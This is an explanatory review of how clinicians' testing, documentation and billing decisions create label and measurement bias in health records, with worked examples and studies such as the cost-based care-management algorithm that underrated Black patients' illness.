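# Label and measurement bias in clinical data shaped by human decisions, and its effect on risk prediction

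## How clinical decisions produce the data that models learn from

Clinical risk models are computer programs that estimate how likely a patient is to have, or to develop, a particular illness. Developers build them from the records of earlier patients, which are a by-product of care. The records show what patients complained of, which tests clinicians ordered, what the clinicians concluded and what was later billed, so a sick person whom nobody examined leaves little trace in them. For example, if clinicians test women less often than equally sick men, the records understate illness among women, and a model trained on them can repeat the understatement in its predictions. Researchers call such errors label bias when they affect the outcome that the model learns to predict, and measurement bias when they affect the information it predicts from.

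### Learning from past patients

Most risk models use supervised learning, which *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) describes as training on data with "ground-truth" labels. These labels can be wrong. The developer starts with a table that has one row per patient or hospital stay. Nearly all the columns hold features, the inputs to the prediction, such as age, temperature, heart rate and earlier diagnoses. One column holds the label, usually 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 if not. Training fits a mathematical function that turns the features into a score. The training program gradually adjusts numbers in the function so that the scores of past patients move closer to their labels. The function can then predict a risk, such as 20%, for a new patient whose outcome is not yet known.

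Hospitals use these scores to decide who gets attention first. They may use a score to identify inpatients who are likely to deteriorate, or to choose discharged patients for a follow-up call. Often a ward only has enough staff to act on the ten or twenty highest scores. In a 2024 national survey, 71% of nonfederal US acute care hospitals reported using predictive models within their electronic record systems, up from 66% a year earlier.

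Calibration is one of the two measures that evaluators mostly use to judge a risk prediction model. It is the agreement between predicted risk and the observed frequency of the outcome. If a model assigns 100 patients a 20% risk of infection and about 20 of them turn out to have one, the model is well calibrated at that level. If 35 do, it underestimates the risk.

The other measure, AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), concerns only ranking. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. If two infected patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three uninfected patients score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient. The model orders five of them correctly and one incorrectly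 (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Halving every score would ruin the model's calibration without changing its AUC, so evaluators need both measures.

Evaluators normally compute both measures against the recorded labels because they have nothing better. If 20 of 100 patients have an infection and clinicians find only 10, a model that gives every patient a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated to the records, but the predicted risk is half the true rate.

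### From a fever to a row in a database

Suppose a 70-year-old man has a fever and a racing pulse because an infection is turning into sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Whether any database records this depends on a series of decisions, beginning with his own decision whether to go to hospital. If he stays at home, the hospital's data will contain no record of this illness. The choice to seek care varies with social circumstances, as Cross and colleagues note, and poorer patients more often split their care between institutions, so one hospital may hold only part of their history. Very ill people, by contrast, tend to have many records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Patients in the fourth class of the anaesthetists'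 health scale, who have severe and life-threatening disease, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients in the first class, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. A researcher who includes only well-documented patients therefore tends to select sicker ones.

In the emergency department, a triage nurse judges how urgent a patient's case is and takes his temperature, pulse and blood pressure, which later become features in a model. If the nurse skips a measurement, its value is missing from the record. If the nurse rates the case as minor, the patient may wait for hours or go home before a doctor has seen him. Whether staff take a measurement can also depend on factors other than the patient's condition, such as payment rules. *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data Use* (Verheij, Curcin and colleagues, 2018) compares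 blood pressure readings in general practice in two countries. The British payment scheme rewarded general practitioners for readings across the whole population, whereas the Dutch scheme rewarded them only for readings from patients with chronic diseases such as diabetes. Averaging the readings from both countries would therefore give a meaningless figure, even if every reading were correct.

Next, a physician decides whether to order tests for infection and organ damage, including a blood culture, in which laboratory staff incubate a blood sample to see whether bacteria grow. This decision often matters most for the label. Having clinicians review thousands of charts to establish who really had sepsis is too expensive, so developers commonly define the outcome by test results. Chang and colleagues point out that many sepsis models use definitions that automatically count untested patients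 as negative.

Even if the physician orders the tests, the results may be missing or wrong. Staff may lose or contaminate a sample, and a culture drawn after the first dose of antibiotics can be negative even though the patient is infected. Some tests also miss disease more often in one group than in another.

The physician then interprets the results and writes a note, which for the same results could name sepsis, pneumonia, or just a fever. Verheij and colleagues suggest that clinicians hesitate to enter an uncertain diagnosis when their own colleagues will see it, and hesitate more over depression than over diabetes. They also cite a case in which payment rules pushed doctors towards coding depression as "low mood". If the physician enters no diagnosis, or puts it only in free text, a later analyst may find abnormal results with no coded diagnosis.

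Clinical data also record treatment decisions. When a physician prescribes antibiotics, the system records the order and its time, and a nurse gives the drugs if the patient accepts them. Developers can use the order as a sign that somebody suspected infection, but that sign is missing when no order is placed. If the patient takes the antibiotics and they work, nobody will observe how the illness would have progressed without treatment.

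The billing code comes last, usually after the man has gone home. A trained coder, who may never have met him, reads the signed notes and translates them into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), the rules for the American version of the classification, reserve "unspecified" codes for cases in which the medical record lacks the detail to support a more specific one. Because the coder can work only from the record, a vague note leads to a vague code, and a diagnosis that the physician never wrote down generally gets no code.

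In the finished table, all of this appears in one row, as if it had been recorded at the same time. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, showed how this can mislead. They took 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital from the public database MIMIC-IV and trained three kinds of model to predict death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same admission. The AUCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that could use the rest of the record. The most predictive codes included "brain death" and "encounter for palliative care". Clinicians could not have used these predictions during the admission, because coders finalise the codes only after discharge. Yet of the 92 published studies the team reviewed that predicted events within an admission, 37 had used that admission's codes as features,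 despite explicit warnings in the database's documentation. Ramadan and colleagues add that billing codes reflect clinical thinking more than the patient's state, which careful handling of the dates does not change.

After clinicians record the data, software extracts it, database staff convert it into a common format, and a researcher chooses which columns and patients to keep. Some patients refuse to share their records, and when researchers link two sources, they have complete information only for people who appear in both. Verheij and colleagues list 13 possible sources of bias along this chain. They based the list on their experience as doctors and database builders, and they say that very little is known about the size or direction of each effect.

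### Health records and insurance claims

The row can come from one of two kinds of source. The first is the electronic health record (EHR), where clinicians document care as they give it. According to *UK research data resources based on primary care electronic health records*, practices create these records to support continuity of care and payment and to serve as a legal document; research is a later use. An EHR holds the man's temperature, his culture result and the physician's notes, but normally only those recorded at the hospital or network that runs the system.

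Insurance claims are the bills that hospitals, doctors and pharmacies send to an insurer. They contain dates, diagnosis codes, procedures and amounts of money. A claim shows that the hospital charged for a blood culture and perhaps that it coded sepsis, but usually not the culture result. Claims also arrive late, by months or even years in some health systems. However, they cover care from many providers, because an insurer receives bills from every provider it pays for a patient.

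That breadth matters when a code is missing. Cross and colleagues describe a hypothetical algorithm that allocates emergency beds partly based on past diagnoses. If another hospital once treated a patient for heart failure, this hospital's EHR has no code for it. The algorithm then can't distinguish the patient from someone with a healthy heart, and assigns a lower score. Insurance claims would probably show the earlier admission if the patient was insured at the time, but neither source would have a record of the man who stayed in bed instead of seeking care.

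### Notation

Five symbols, following Chang and colleagues, are enough to describe all this.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The group a patient belongs to | Sex, race, or which hospital he went to |
| X | The features | Age, temperature, pulse, earlier diagnoses |
| T | The testing decision: 1 if tested, 0 if not | Whether the physician ordered the tests |
| Y | The true outcome: 1 if present, 0 if absent | Whether he really had sepsis |
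| Ỹ | The recorded label | What the outcome column holds |

Clinical prediction models are meant to predict a patient's true condition, Y, but the dataset has no column for it. Chang and colleagues assume for simplicity that the test is always right, so the recorded label Ỹ equals Y if the patient was tested (T = 1) and 0 if not (T = 0), whatever the truth. A model trained on these data estimates P(Ỹ = 1 | X), the probability of a positive *record* given the features X, while the physician wants P(Y = 1 | X). Developers can instead drop the untested patients, but the model then estimates P(Y = 1 | X, T = 1), the risk among patients whom somebody thought worth testing. Many avoid this option because the result may apply only to the small fraction of patients who get the test.

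Other outcomes have their own versions of T. For a label built from diagnosis codes, T is whether a clinician recorded the diagnosis. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that labels are produced by testing, coding, documentation and administrative rules, and reflect those processes.

Chang and colleagues assume that, apart from chance, the decision to test a patient (T) depends only on the patient's group (A) and features (X). A physician at the bedside may also notice that the patient looks grey, or hear from his daughter that he has not been himself since morning. If nobody enters this into the system, it influences T but does not appear in X.

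### Verification bias and selective labels

Statisticians had already found the same problem in studies of diagnostic tests. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described it in 1978 as work-up bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed it in 1983 as verification bias, the name still used. Researchers measure a test's accuracy by comparing it with a gold standard, a procedure that settles whether the disease is present. But the gold standard is often invasive or expensive, so doctors reserve it for patients who already look likely to be ill. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose PSA exceeds some threshold, so little information exists about cancer in men below it.

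A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Of 1,000 men, 100 have a high PSA. Doctors biopsy all 100 and find 40 cancers. They biopsy only 90 of the 900 men with a low PSA and find 9 cancers. Among the men who had a biopsy, the PSA test detected 40 of 49 cancers, a sensitivity (the share of diseased people whom the test detects) of 82%. Its specificity (the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears) seems to be 81 out of 141, or 57%.

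Begg and Greenes's correction takes the cancer rate among biopsied men with each test result and applies it to all men with that result. One in ten of the biopsied low-PSA men had cancer, which implies 90 cancers among all 900. By this estimate, the test caught 40 of 130 cancers, a sensitivity of 31%, and its specificity rises to 93%. The correction assumes that the 90 low-PSA men who had a biopsy resemble the 810 who did not, which is false if doctors chose the 90 because they felt a lump.

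This bias was common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites several reviews of the published literature, one of which found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease and another in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. It could occur even when investigators tried to avoid it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a large study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the gold-standard angiogram. For the other 74, the investigators had to rely on whether signs of a clot appeared later.

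In machine learning, *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave the problem a formal treatment, with bail as the leading example. Whether a defendant will fail to return to court becomes known only if a judge releases the defendant, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. The medical parallel is close, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) traces the line of work from Ransohoff and Feinstein through Begg and Greenes to Lakkaraju. In the PSA example, a laboratory result largely determines who gets a biopsy, and a statistician can adjust for that result. But judges and physicians also act on impressions that never reach the data, and Lakkaraju's team designed their method for comparing human and machine decisions with those impressions in mind. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the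 decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) identifies the central difficulty as having to judge a new system with data from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

Outcomes go unrecorded more often in some groups of patients than in others, because groups differ in how readily they seek care and how readily clinicians test and diagnose them. When one group has less recorded disease, the records alone are not enough to tell whether it is healthier or clinicians looked less hard. For this reason, *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls label biases "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data".

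## Label bias and measurement bias: definitions and effects

Researchers agree that clinical decisions leave errors in the data, but their terms for these errors are inconsistent. "Measurement bias" can refer to errors in the outcome, in the features, or in both, so two papers on measurement bias may be about different problems.

### Rival usages

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) uses "measurement bias" most broadly, applying it to the choice and measurement of both features and labels. One of its examples is that doctors more often miss or misdiagnose conditions in women when self-reported pain is a symptom, so "diagnosed with condition X" is a biased proxy for "has condition X".

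In their review *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026) call labeling bias "a type of measurement bias in outcomes". They mention hospitalisation rates as a poor substitute for disease severity, because people who can't afford or reach a hospital look healthier than they are.

Nazer, Zatarah and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation*, define measurement bias to include both faulty devices, such as pulse oximeters, and wrong diagnoses that reflect a practitioner's prejudice. They reserve label bias for an outcome that is "differentially ascertained or has a different meaning across groups". For example, communities with frequent cancer screening have more recorded cancer, so an algorithm that directs screening to places with high recorded rates will favour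 communities that are already screened often. Under these definitions, if a doctor mistakes a heart attack for anxiety because the patient is a woman, the error could count as either bias.

Other researchers use "measurement bias" only for errors in features. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, give the example of measuring job stability by "days worked in the past three years", which understates the stability of women who took maternity leave. They use "label bias" for errors in the outcome. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) similarly divides measurement error into label bias and feature bias.

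Other definitions of label bias depend on the pattern of the errors. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* counts any label errors that are not completely random within a patient group, including those that arise when doctors underdiagnose a disease equally in everyone. *FAIRLABEL* (2023) would not count those errors, because it requires bias to depend on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, and to run in one direction. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses "target variable bias" as an umbrella term for the statistical biases that affect proxy labels, including the choice of a bad proxy such as health costs.

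Here, label bias means systematic error in the recorded label, usually of different size in different groups. Measurement bias means systematic error in a recorded feature, where the error differs between groups. Adriaensen and colleagues make a similar distinction. It matters because error in the label changes what the model predicts, for example diagnoses instead of disease. Error in a feature doesn't change the target, but it affects how well the model predicts and for whom.

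### When recording depends on the group

An error in the label is group-independent if, among people with the same true outcome Y, the recorded label Ỹ does not depend on the group A:

P(Ỹ | Y, A) = P(Ỹ | Y)

Label error is group-independent when a sick person's chance of a positive record is the same in every group, and a healthy person's chance is too. If either chance differs between groups, the error is group-dependent. Adriaensen and colleagues note that with a yes-or-no label and two groups, four probabilities describe the whole error mechanism. These are, for each group, the chance that a sick person is recorded as healthy and the chance that a healthy person is recorded as sick.

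Applied to records instead of a test, sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the records show as sick, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom they show as healthy. If p is the true prevalence,

recorded prevalence = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The recorded prevalence of a disease is the share of people who are sick and have a positive record, plus the share who are healthy but have a positive record. When the disease is rare, the second share can be larger. For example, if 1% of people are ill and the records have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, the recorded prevalence is 0.9% + 1.98% = 2.88%, nearly three times the true figure.

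In much of medicine, missed cases are the bigger problem. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) report in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* that around 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or hypertension are undiagnosed. So the following hypothetical numbers are not extreme. Two groups of 1,000 patients each have a true prevalence of 20%, and no healthy person is recorded as having the disease. Doctors find and record 90% of the cases in group 1 but only 60% in group 2.

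| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Recorded cases | 180 (18%) | 120 (12%) |
| Average risk predicted by a model calibrated to the records | 18% | 12% |
| Shortfall against the records | 0 points | 0 points |
| Shortfall against the truth | 2 points | 8 points |

The groups are equally sick, but the model gives group 2 an average risk one-third lower.

Errors that are equally common in every group can also do harm. If doctors diagnosed 60% of cases in both groups, the model would underestimate risk in both, and by more percentage points in the sicker group. A true prevalence of 10% would appear as 6%, and one of 30% would appear as 18%. The model would still rank patients correctly by risk.

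### Why an audit on the same records finds nothing

An auditor who checks the model's calibration separately in each group finds that the predicted risk and the recorded rate are both 12% in group 2, and passes the model. AUC is unlikely to reveal the error either. Suppose that the true AUC is 0.80 in both groups and that the missed cases are a random subset of all cases. Counting the missed cases as healthy pulls the measured AUC slightly towards 0.5, to about 0.79 in group 1 and 0.77 in group 2. The auditor would have no reason to suspect that the predicted risk in group 2 is 8 points too low.

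The harm becomes visible only when the predictions are used to make decisions. Suppose the hospital offers a follow-up call to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 15%, and that within each group doctors miss the same share of cases at every level of risk. The model's predicted risk is then 0.9 times the true risk in group 1 and 0.6 times the true risk in group 2. Patients therefore qualify for a call at a true risk of about 17% in group 1 and 25% in group 2.

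Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, prove a general version of this for a firm that accepts or rejects applicants. When earlier decision-makers have missed qualified people in the disadvantaged group, the firm raises its acceptance threshold for that group but not for the other group. The firm also loses money. The error persists because rejected applicants never get the chance to prove the label wrong. Similarly, a patient who gets no follow-up call may stay undiagnosed.

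Their model also covers healthy people wrongly recorded as sick (in their terms, unqualified people labelled as qualified). This error is largest for patients at low risk. If 10% of healthy people are recorded as sick, a true risk of 5% becomes a recorded risk of 14.5%, while 50% becomes only 55%. Missed cases have the largest effect, in percentage points, on patients at high risk. If 40% of cases are missed, a true risk of 50% is recorded as 30%, and one of 5% as 3%.

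If the recorded cases are a random sample of the true ones, an audit can still fairly estimate a model's true positive rate, the share of true cases it flags, by using the share of recorded cases it flags. Liao and Naghizadeh find that a decision rule built to equalise this rate across groups on the biased data still equalises it on correct data. A rule built to equalise false positive rates does not equalise them on correct data, because some of the people recorded as healthy are sick. But doctors rarely miss cases at random. They tend to miss the mild and unusual ones, which a model may also be least likely to flag.

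Hiding group membership from the model does not solve the problem. If the two groups in the example are otherwise alike, the model predicts 15% for everyone, which is 5 points too low in both. An auditor with the same records would see 15% predicted and 12% recorded in group 2, and would conclude that the model overestimates that group's risk. A developer might respond by adding group membership as a feature. The predicted and recorded rates would then match, but the predictions for group 2 would be 3 points further from the true risk.

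No one can work out the 60% recording rate from the records. A recorded prevalence of 12% fits a true prevalence of 12% with perfect recording, 20% with 60% of cases recorded, or 40% with 30% recorded. Equal recorded rates can also come from different true rates, since 90% of a 20% prevalence and 60% of a 30% prevalence both give 18%. Adriaensen and colleagues have the same problem when they correct for label bias. If their program has to learn the error rates and the classifier together, several solutions fit the data equally well, and some of them are biased. They therefore take the error rates from expert knowledge, or from a small subset of people for whom they have both the biased and the correct label. A second proxy label can sometimes help too, under further assumptions.

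### A wrong feature with a correct label

Suppose the records capture every stroke, and the risk of stroke is 5% at a systolic blood pressure of 130, 6% at 140 and 7% at 150. A badly fitting cuff adds 10 to every reading in group 2. Among patients with a recorded pressure of 150, those in group 1 have a 7% risk, but those in group 2 have a true pressure of 140 and a 6% risk. If there are equally many of each, a model that does not include group as an input predicts 6.5% for all of them. This prediction is half a percentage point too high for group 2 and half a percentage point too low for group 1, so the cuff error also makes predictions wrong for patients whose own readings are right.

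An audit works this time because the strokes are recorded correctly, so comparing predicted and observed risk in each group exposes the error. Adding group membership as a feature also works, because the model can then learn that a reading of 150 means a 6% risk in group 2. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* makes this argument with drug arrests, which overstate past offending among Black defendants relative to white ones. If the label is accurate, a model that includes race can learn to give less weight to Black defendants' drug arrests. The paper concludes that feature bias is often manageable, while label bias is "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning".

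Giving the model each patient's group works well in the cuff example because the error is the same for everyone in group 2. If the cuff added 20 to half of the group's readings and nothing to the rest, a model given the group could still get the average risk right at each reading. But it could not distinguish a patient with a true pressure of 130 from one with a true pressure of 150 when both readings are 150.

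Adding group membership as a predictor tends to help when a feature is wrong, but it can make predictions worse when the label is wrong. A developer may see the same symptom in both cases, a model that looks miscalibrated for one group.

### What happens with real data

To measure label bias directly, researchers need a dataset with both a biased label and a better one. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a US government health survey. Its staff ask participants whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with diabetes, and also test their blood. The team used data on 18,000 adults from 2011 to 2018 and counted them as diabetic if they had either a doctor's diagnosis or a positive blood test.

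With this combined label, a model that used age and body mass index but not race was miscalibrated. Among people with a predicted risk of 1%, about 0.5% of White participants and 1.6% of Asian participants had diabetes. Adding race and ethnicity as features removed the miscalibration. The same body mass index goes with different risks in different groups, and the label was accurate enough for the model to learn these differences.

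The team then trained a model on the doctor's diagnosis alone, again with race and ethnicity among the features. Its scores were too low for every group when judged against the combined label, and the gap was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic participants. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that differences in access to care explain part of this pattern, since people with fewer doctor visits have fewer chances to be diagnosed. The scores could lead to too little screening in all groups, especially these three. The combined label depends much less on who goes to the doctor, although it can still be wrong because a single blood test can be wrong.

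Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues simulated a progressive disease in a population of 50,000 patients, a fifth of whom belonged to an underdiagnosed group. In each period, doctors tested 5% of that group's members with early disease and 10% of the other group's. They tested 30% of people with late disease in both groups. Over 200 runs, a standard model underestimated risk in the underdiagnosed group. On average, the group would have had 1.34 diagnoses for every one the model predicted if its members had been tested at the other group's rate. The model must have underestimated actual disease by even more, since the better-tested group also had undiagnosed cases.

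Other researchers study label bias by deliberately adding errors to labels they trust. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment with medical images in which researchers relabelled 25% of the sick people in one group as healthy. For each dataset and grouping, they trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested all of them on correct labels. When the images revealed little about a patient's group, the mislabelled group lost little accuracy, because the models learned what disease looks like from everyone's images and most labels were right. The more easily a model could tell the groups apart, the more accuracy the mislabelled group lost. The other group usually lost no accuracy, although it did in one experiment that split patients by sex. Leaving race or sex out of the features therefore gives little protection when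 a model can infer it from the image.

Mislabelling can also matter more than a shortage of data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compares removing members of a disadvantaged group from the training data with switching some of the group's positive labels to negative. Switching labels widened the gap in true positive rates considerably more, and switching even a small proportion of labels had a sizeable effect.

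Biased labels can also cause harm after training, when a developer chooses the threshold, the score above which the model flags a patient. Developers normally choose it using a validation set, data kept out of training, which contains the same label errors. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) tests the effect on models that classify breast density from mammograms. In one experiment, the errors affected a group that the model could not recognise from the images. When the threshold was chosen on correct labels, the results were almost the same as for a model trained only on correct labels. Choosing it on the biased labels instead lowered the true positive rate by nearly 0.10 in every group, including the correctly labelled ones. The model's scores were still good, so a small set of correct labels would have been enough to choose a suitable threshold.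 But when the errors affected a small group that the model could recognise, that group's true positive rate fell whichever labels the researchers used to choose the threshold.

### Noise, unrepresentative samples and real differences

Label bias differs from random noise, which comes from mistakes unrelated to the patient, such as a tired coder occasionally ticking the wrong box. With enough data, random errors in a numeric outcome don't change the parameters of a linear regression if the errors average zero. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* makes this claim about random noise in general, but it doesn't always hold. If coders flip 10% of yes-or-no labels at random, a true risk of 5% becomes a recorded risk of 14%, while a risk of 50% stays the same. A model trained on these labels still ranks patients correctly, but its risk estimates are wrong. Random error in a feature weakens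 the apparent link between that feature and the outcome.

Systematic errors harm predictions differently from random errors because they are related to the patient's characteristics. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) shows that, in linear regression, a proxy label degrades predictions of the true outcome through its error's correlation with that outcome and with the features. For example, a patient's number of past clinic visits may raise the chance of a diagnosis without raising the chance of disease. A model that uses this number will predict recorded diagnoses better but the disease itself worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) derives conditions under which dropping a feature is guaranteed to improve predictions of the true outcome, even though the feature would improve performance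 in an audit against the recorded label.

Random label noise can also make a model look unfair. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* cites a study of standard chest X-ray datasets in which the oldest patients had the noisiest labels. A model will score worse on those patients even if its diagnoses are just as accurate for them as for other patients. Comparing test results between groups therefore cannot prove whether a model is biased.

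An unrepresentative sample is another separate problem. Nazer and colleagues describe a model for acute kidney injury built from the records of over 700,000 US veterans. More than 90% of them were men, and the average age was 62, so the model may be unreliable for young women even if every label is correct. Adding records from young women would help with this problem, but adding records does not correct label bias. With a million patients in group 2 of the earlier example, the recorded prevalence would still be 12%, with a smaller margin of error.

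Groups may also really differ in how often they get a disease or in how it appears. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) distinguish three kinds of difference in medical images. A prevalence disparity is a difference in how common the disease is in the data, as with Alzheimer's disease in older and younger people. A presentation disparity is a difference in how the same disease looks, for instance because doctors in one region refer patients for scans at a later stage. An annotation disparity is a difference in how people or software assign the labels, which corresponds to label bias. Their example is a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports less accurately in Spanish than in English.

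The appropriate response to a disparity depends on its cause. Forcing a model to ignore signs of age would make it worse at predicting Alzheimer's disease, because the link with age is real. Yet Jones and colleagues show that for each kind of disparity, a legitimate difference and an unfair one can look identical in the data. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) also points out that if a chest X-ray dataset contains more sick men than sick women, this may come from some combination of physiology, demographics and past inequalities in healthcare.

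A real difference between groups can still be unjust. If poverty and polluted air make one group sicker, correct records will show more disease in that group. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* uses the term "historical bias" for accurate data about a world that should be different. Lowering the group's recorded rate to match everyone else's would hide illness that needs treatment.

### Codes with two roles and disputed diagnoses

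Whether an error counts as label bias or measurement bias depends on how a model uses the data. For example, hospitals might enter a billing code for diabetes for 90% of diabetics in group 1 and 60% in group 2. In a model that predicts diabetes, the code is the label, and the missing codes produce the shortfalls in the table above.

Suppose that another model uses the code as a feature to predict heart attacks, all of which the records capture, and that the risk is 10% for diabetics and 4% for everyone else. In group 1, 20 of the 820 patients without a code are diabetic, and the average risk among the 820 is 4.1%. In group 2, 80 of the 880 patients without a code are diabetic, and the average risk is 4.5%. A model that also uses group as a feature will predict these averages for patients without a code, and it will be well calibrated in both groups. But it will give the 80 uncoded diabetics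 in group 2 a risk of 4.5% when their true risk is 10%, and make a similar error for only 20 people in group 1. Missing codes therefore leave each group's average prediction correct when the code is a feature, whereas they make the average prediction for a whole group too low when the code is the label.

Developers sometimes use the same kind of code as both feature and label, as when they use past heart failure codes to predict future ones. Patients with frequent doctor visits collect more codes in both periods. The errors in the feature and the label then have a common cause, so past codes look like better predictors of heart failure than they are. Knowing the patient's group does not correct this, because that solution for a wrong feature assumes a correct label.

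Both definitions of bias assume that a true value exists, so they are harder to apply when the criteria for a diagnosis are disputed. Jones and colleagues give the example of osteoporosis. Patients with the same signs on a CT scan may receive different diagnoses depending on their age, because doctors consider how common osteoporosis and similar diseases are at each age. The recorded label has an age-dependent error if the true outcome is defined as a certain appearance of the bone, but it may have no error if the true outcome is defined as the most reasonable diagnosis given all the evidence, including age. Jones and colleagues treat this use of age as legitimate, but advise checking whether the hospitals that will use the model diagnose in the same way.

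When experts disagree about the criteria, p in the formula for recorded prevalence has no single value. Suppose a strict definition of a syndrome counts 100 people in a group of 1,000 as ill, a broad definition counts 200, and the records show 120. Doctors have missed at least 80 cases under the broad definition, and at least 20 of the recorded patients do not have the syndrome under the strict one. A researcher can calculate the label bias under each definition, but choosing between them is a medical judgement that data on recorded diagnoses cannot settle.

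## Health costs used as a measure of illness

General ill health is even harder to define than a disputed syndrome, so a developer who wants to predict it needs a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the true outcome. In the United States, the usual choice has been the cost of care. Insurance claims record this cost for every patient, in the same unit for every disease, and sicker people cost more on average. But *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that a widely used model trained on costs gave Black patients the same scores as White patients who were considerably healthier.

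### An algorithm for choosing who gets extra help

Many US health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, health systems use commercial prediction models to choose the patients. By industry estimates, they and other payers apply such models to roughly 200 million people a year.

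The model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied uses a year of insurance claims data. Its features are age, sex, type of insurance, diagnosis and procedure codes, medications and detailed costs. The manufacturer deliberately left out race. The label is the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the large academic hospital that supplied the data, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme. For anyone above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent background data to the patient's primary care doctor, who was asked to consider whether the programme would help.

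Outside researchers rarely learn what label a company used, but this team had the features, the label, the scores and data on the patients' later health. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, all of whom had insurance.

The team compared Black and White patients with the same score. If R is the score, H is a measure of illness in the year the score refers to, and E stands for an average, a model without racial bias would satisfy

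E[H | R, A = Black] = E[H | R, A = White]

The main measure of health (H) was the number of active chronic conditions in the patient's electronic health record. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had systolic blood pressure 5.7 points higher and HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, 0.6 percentage points higher. Their kidney function was worse, their anaemia more severe and their cholesterol higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the team calculated that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6% difference in deaths from all causes, and the blood sugar gap implies a 30% difference.

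To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They compared the White patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

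### Good predictions of cost, poor predictions of need

Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients; in the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the model's calibration against cost, its label, would have passed it. In slides for a talk, Mullainathan (2021), who co-wrote the study, described what the model did well as one clue to what was going wrong.

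This happened because illness and spending were related differently in the two groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. The difference was $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant instead of their number.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A model that predicts costs perfectly will give the same score, $8,000, to a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. More data or a better algorithm would not help, because the model's cost predictions are already exact. The error comes entirely from the hospital's use of predicted cost as a measure of need.

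Black patients in the study cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, so comparing average spending would not have revealed the bias. Black patients were also sicker, with 1.90 active conditions against 1.20, and at White patients' rates of spending, their extra illness would have led to a larger difference in cost. Leaving out race did not prevent the bias, because the features included past costs and procedures, which already reflect how much care a patient tends to get.

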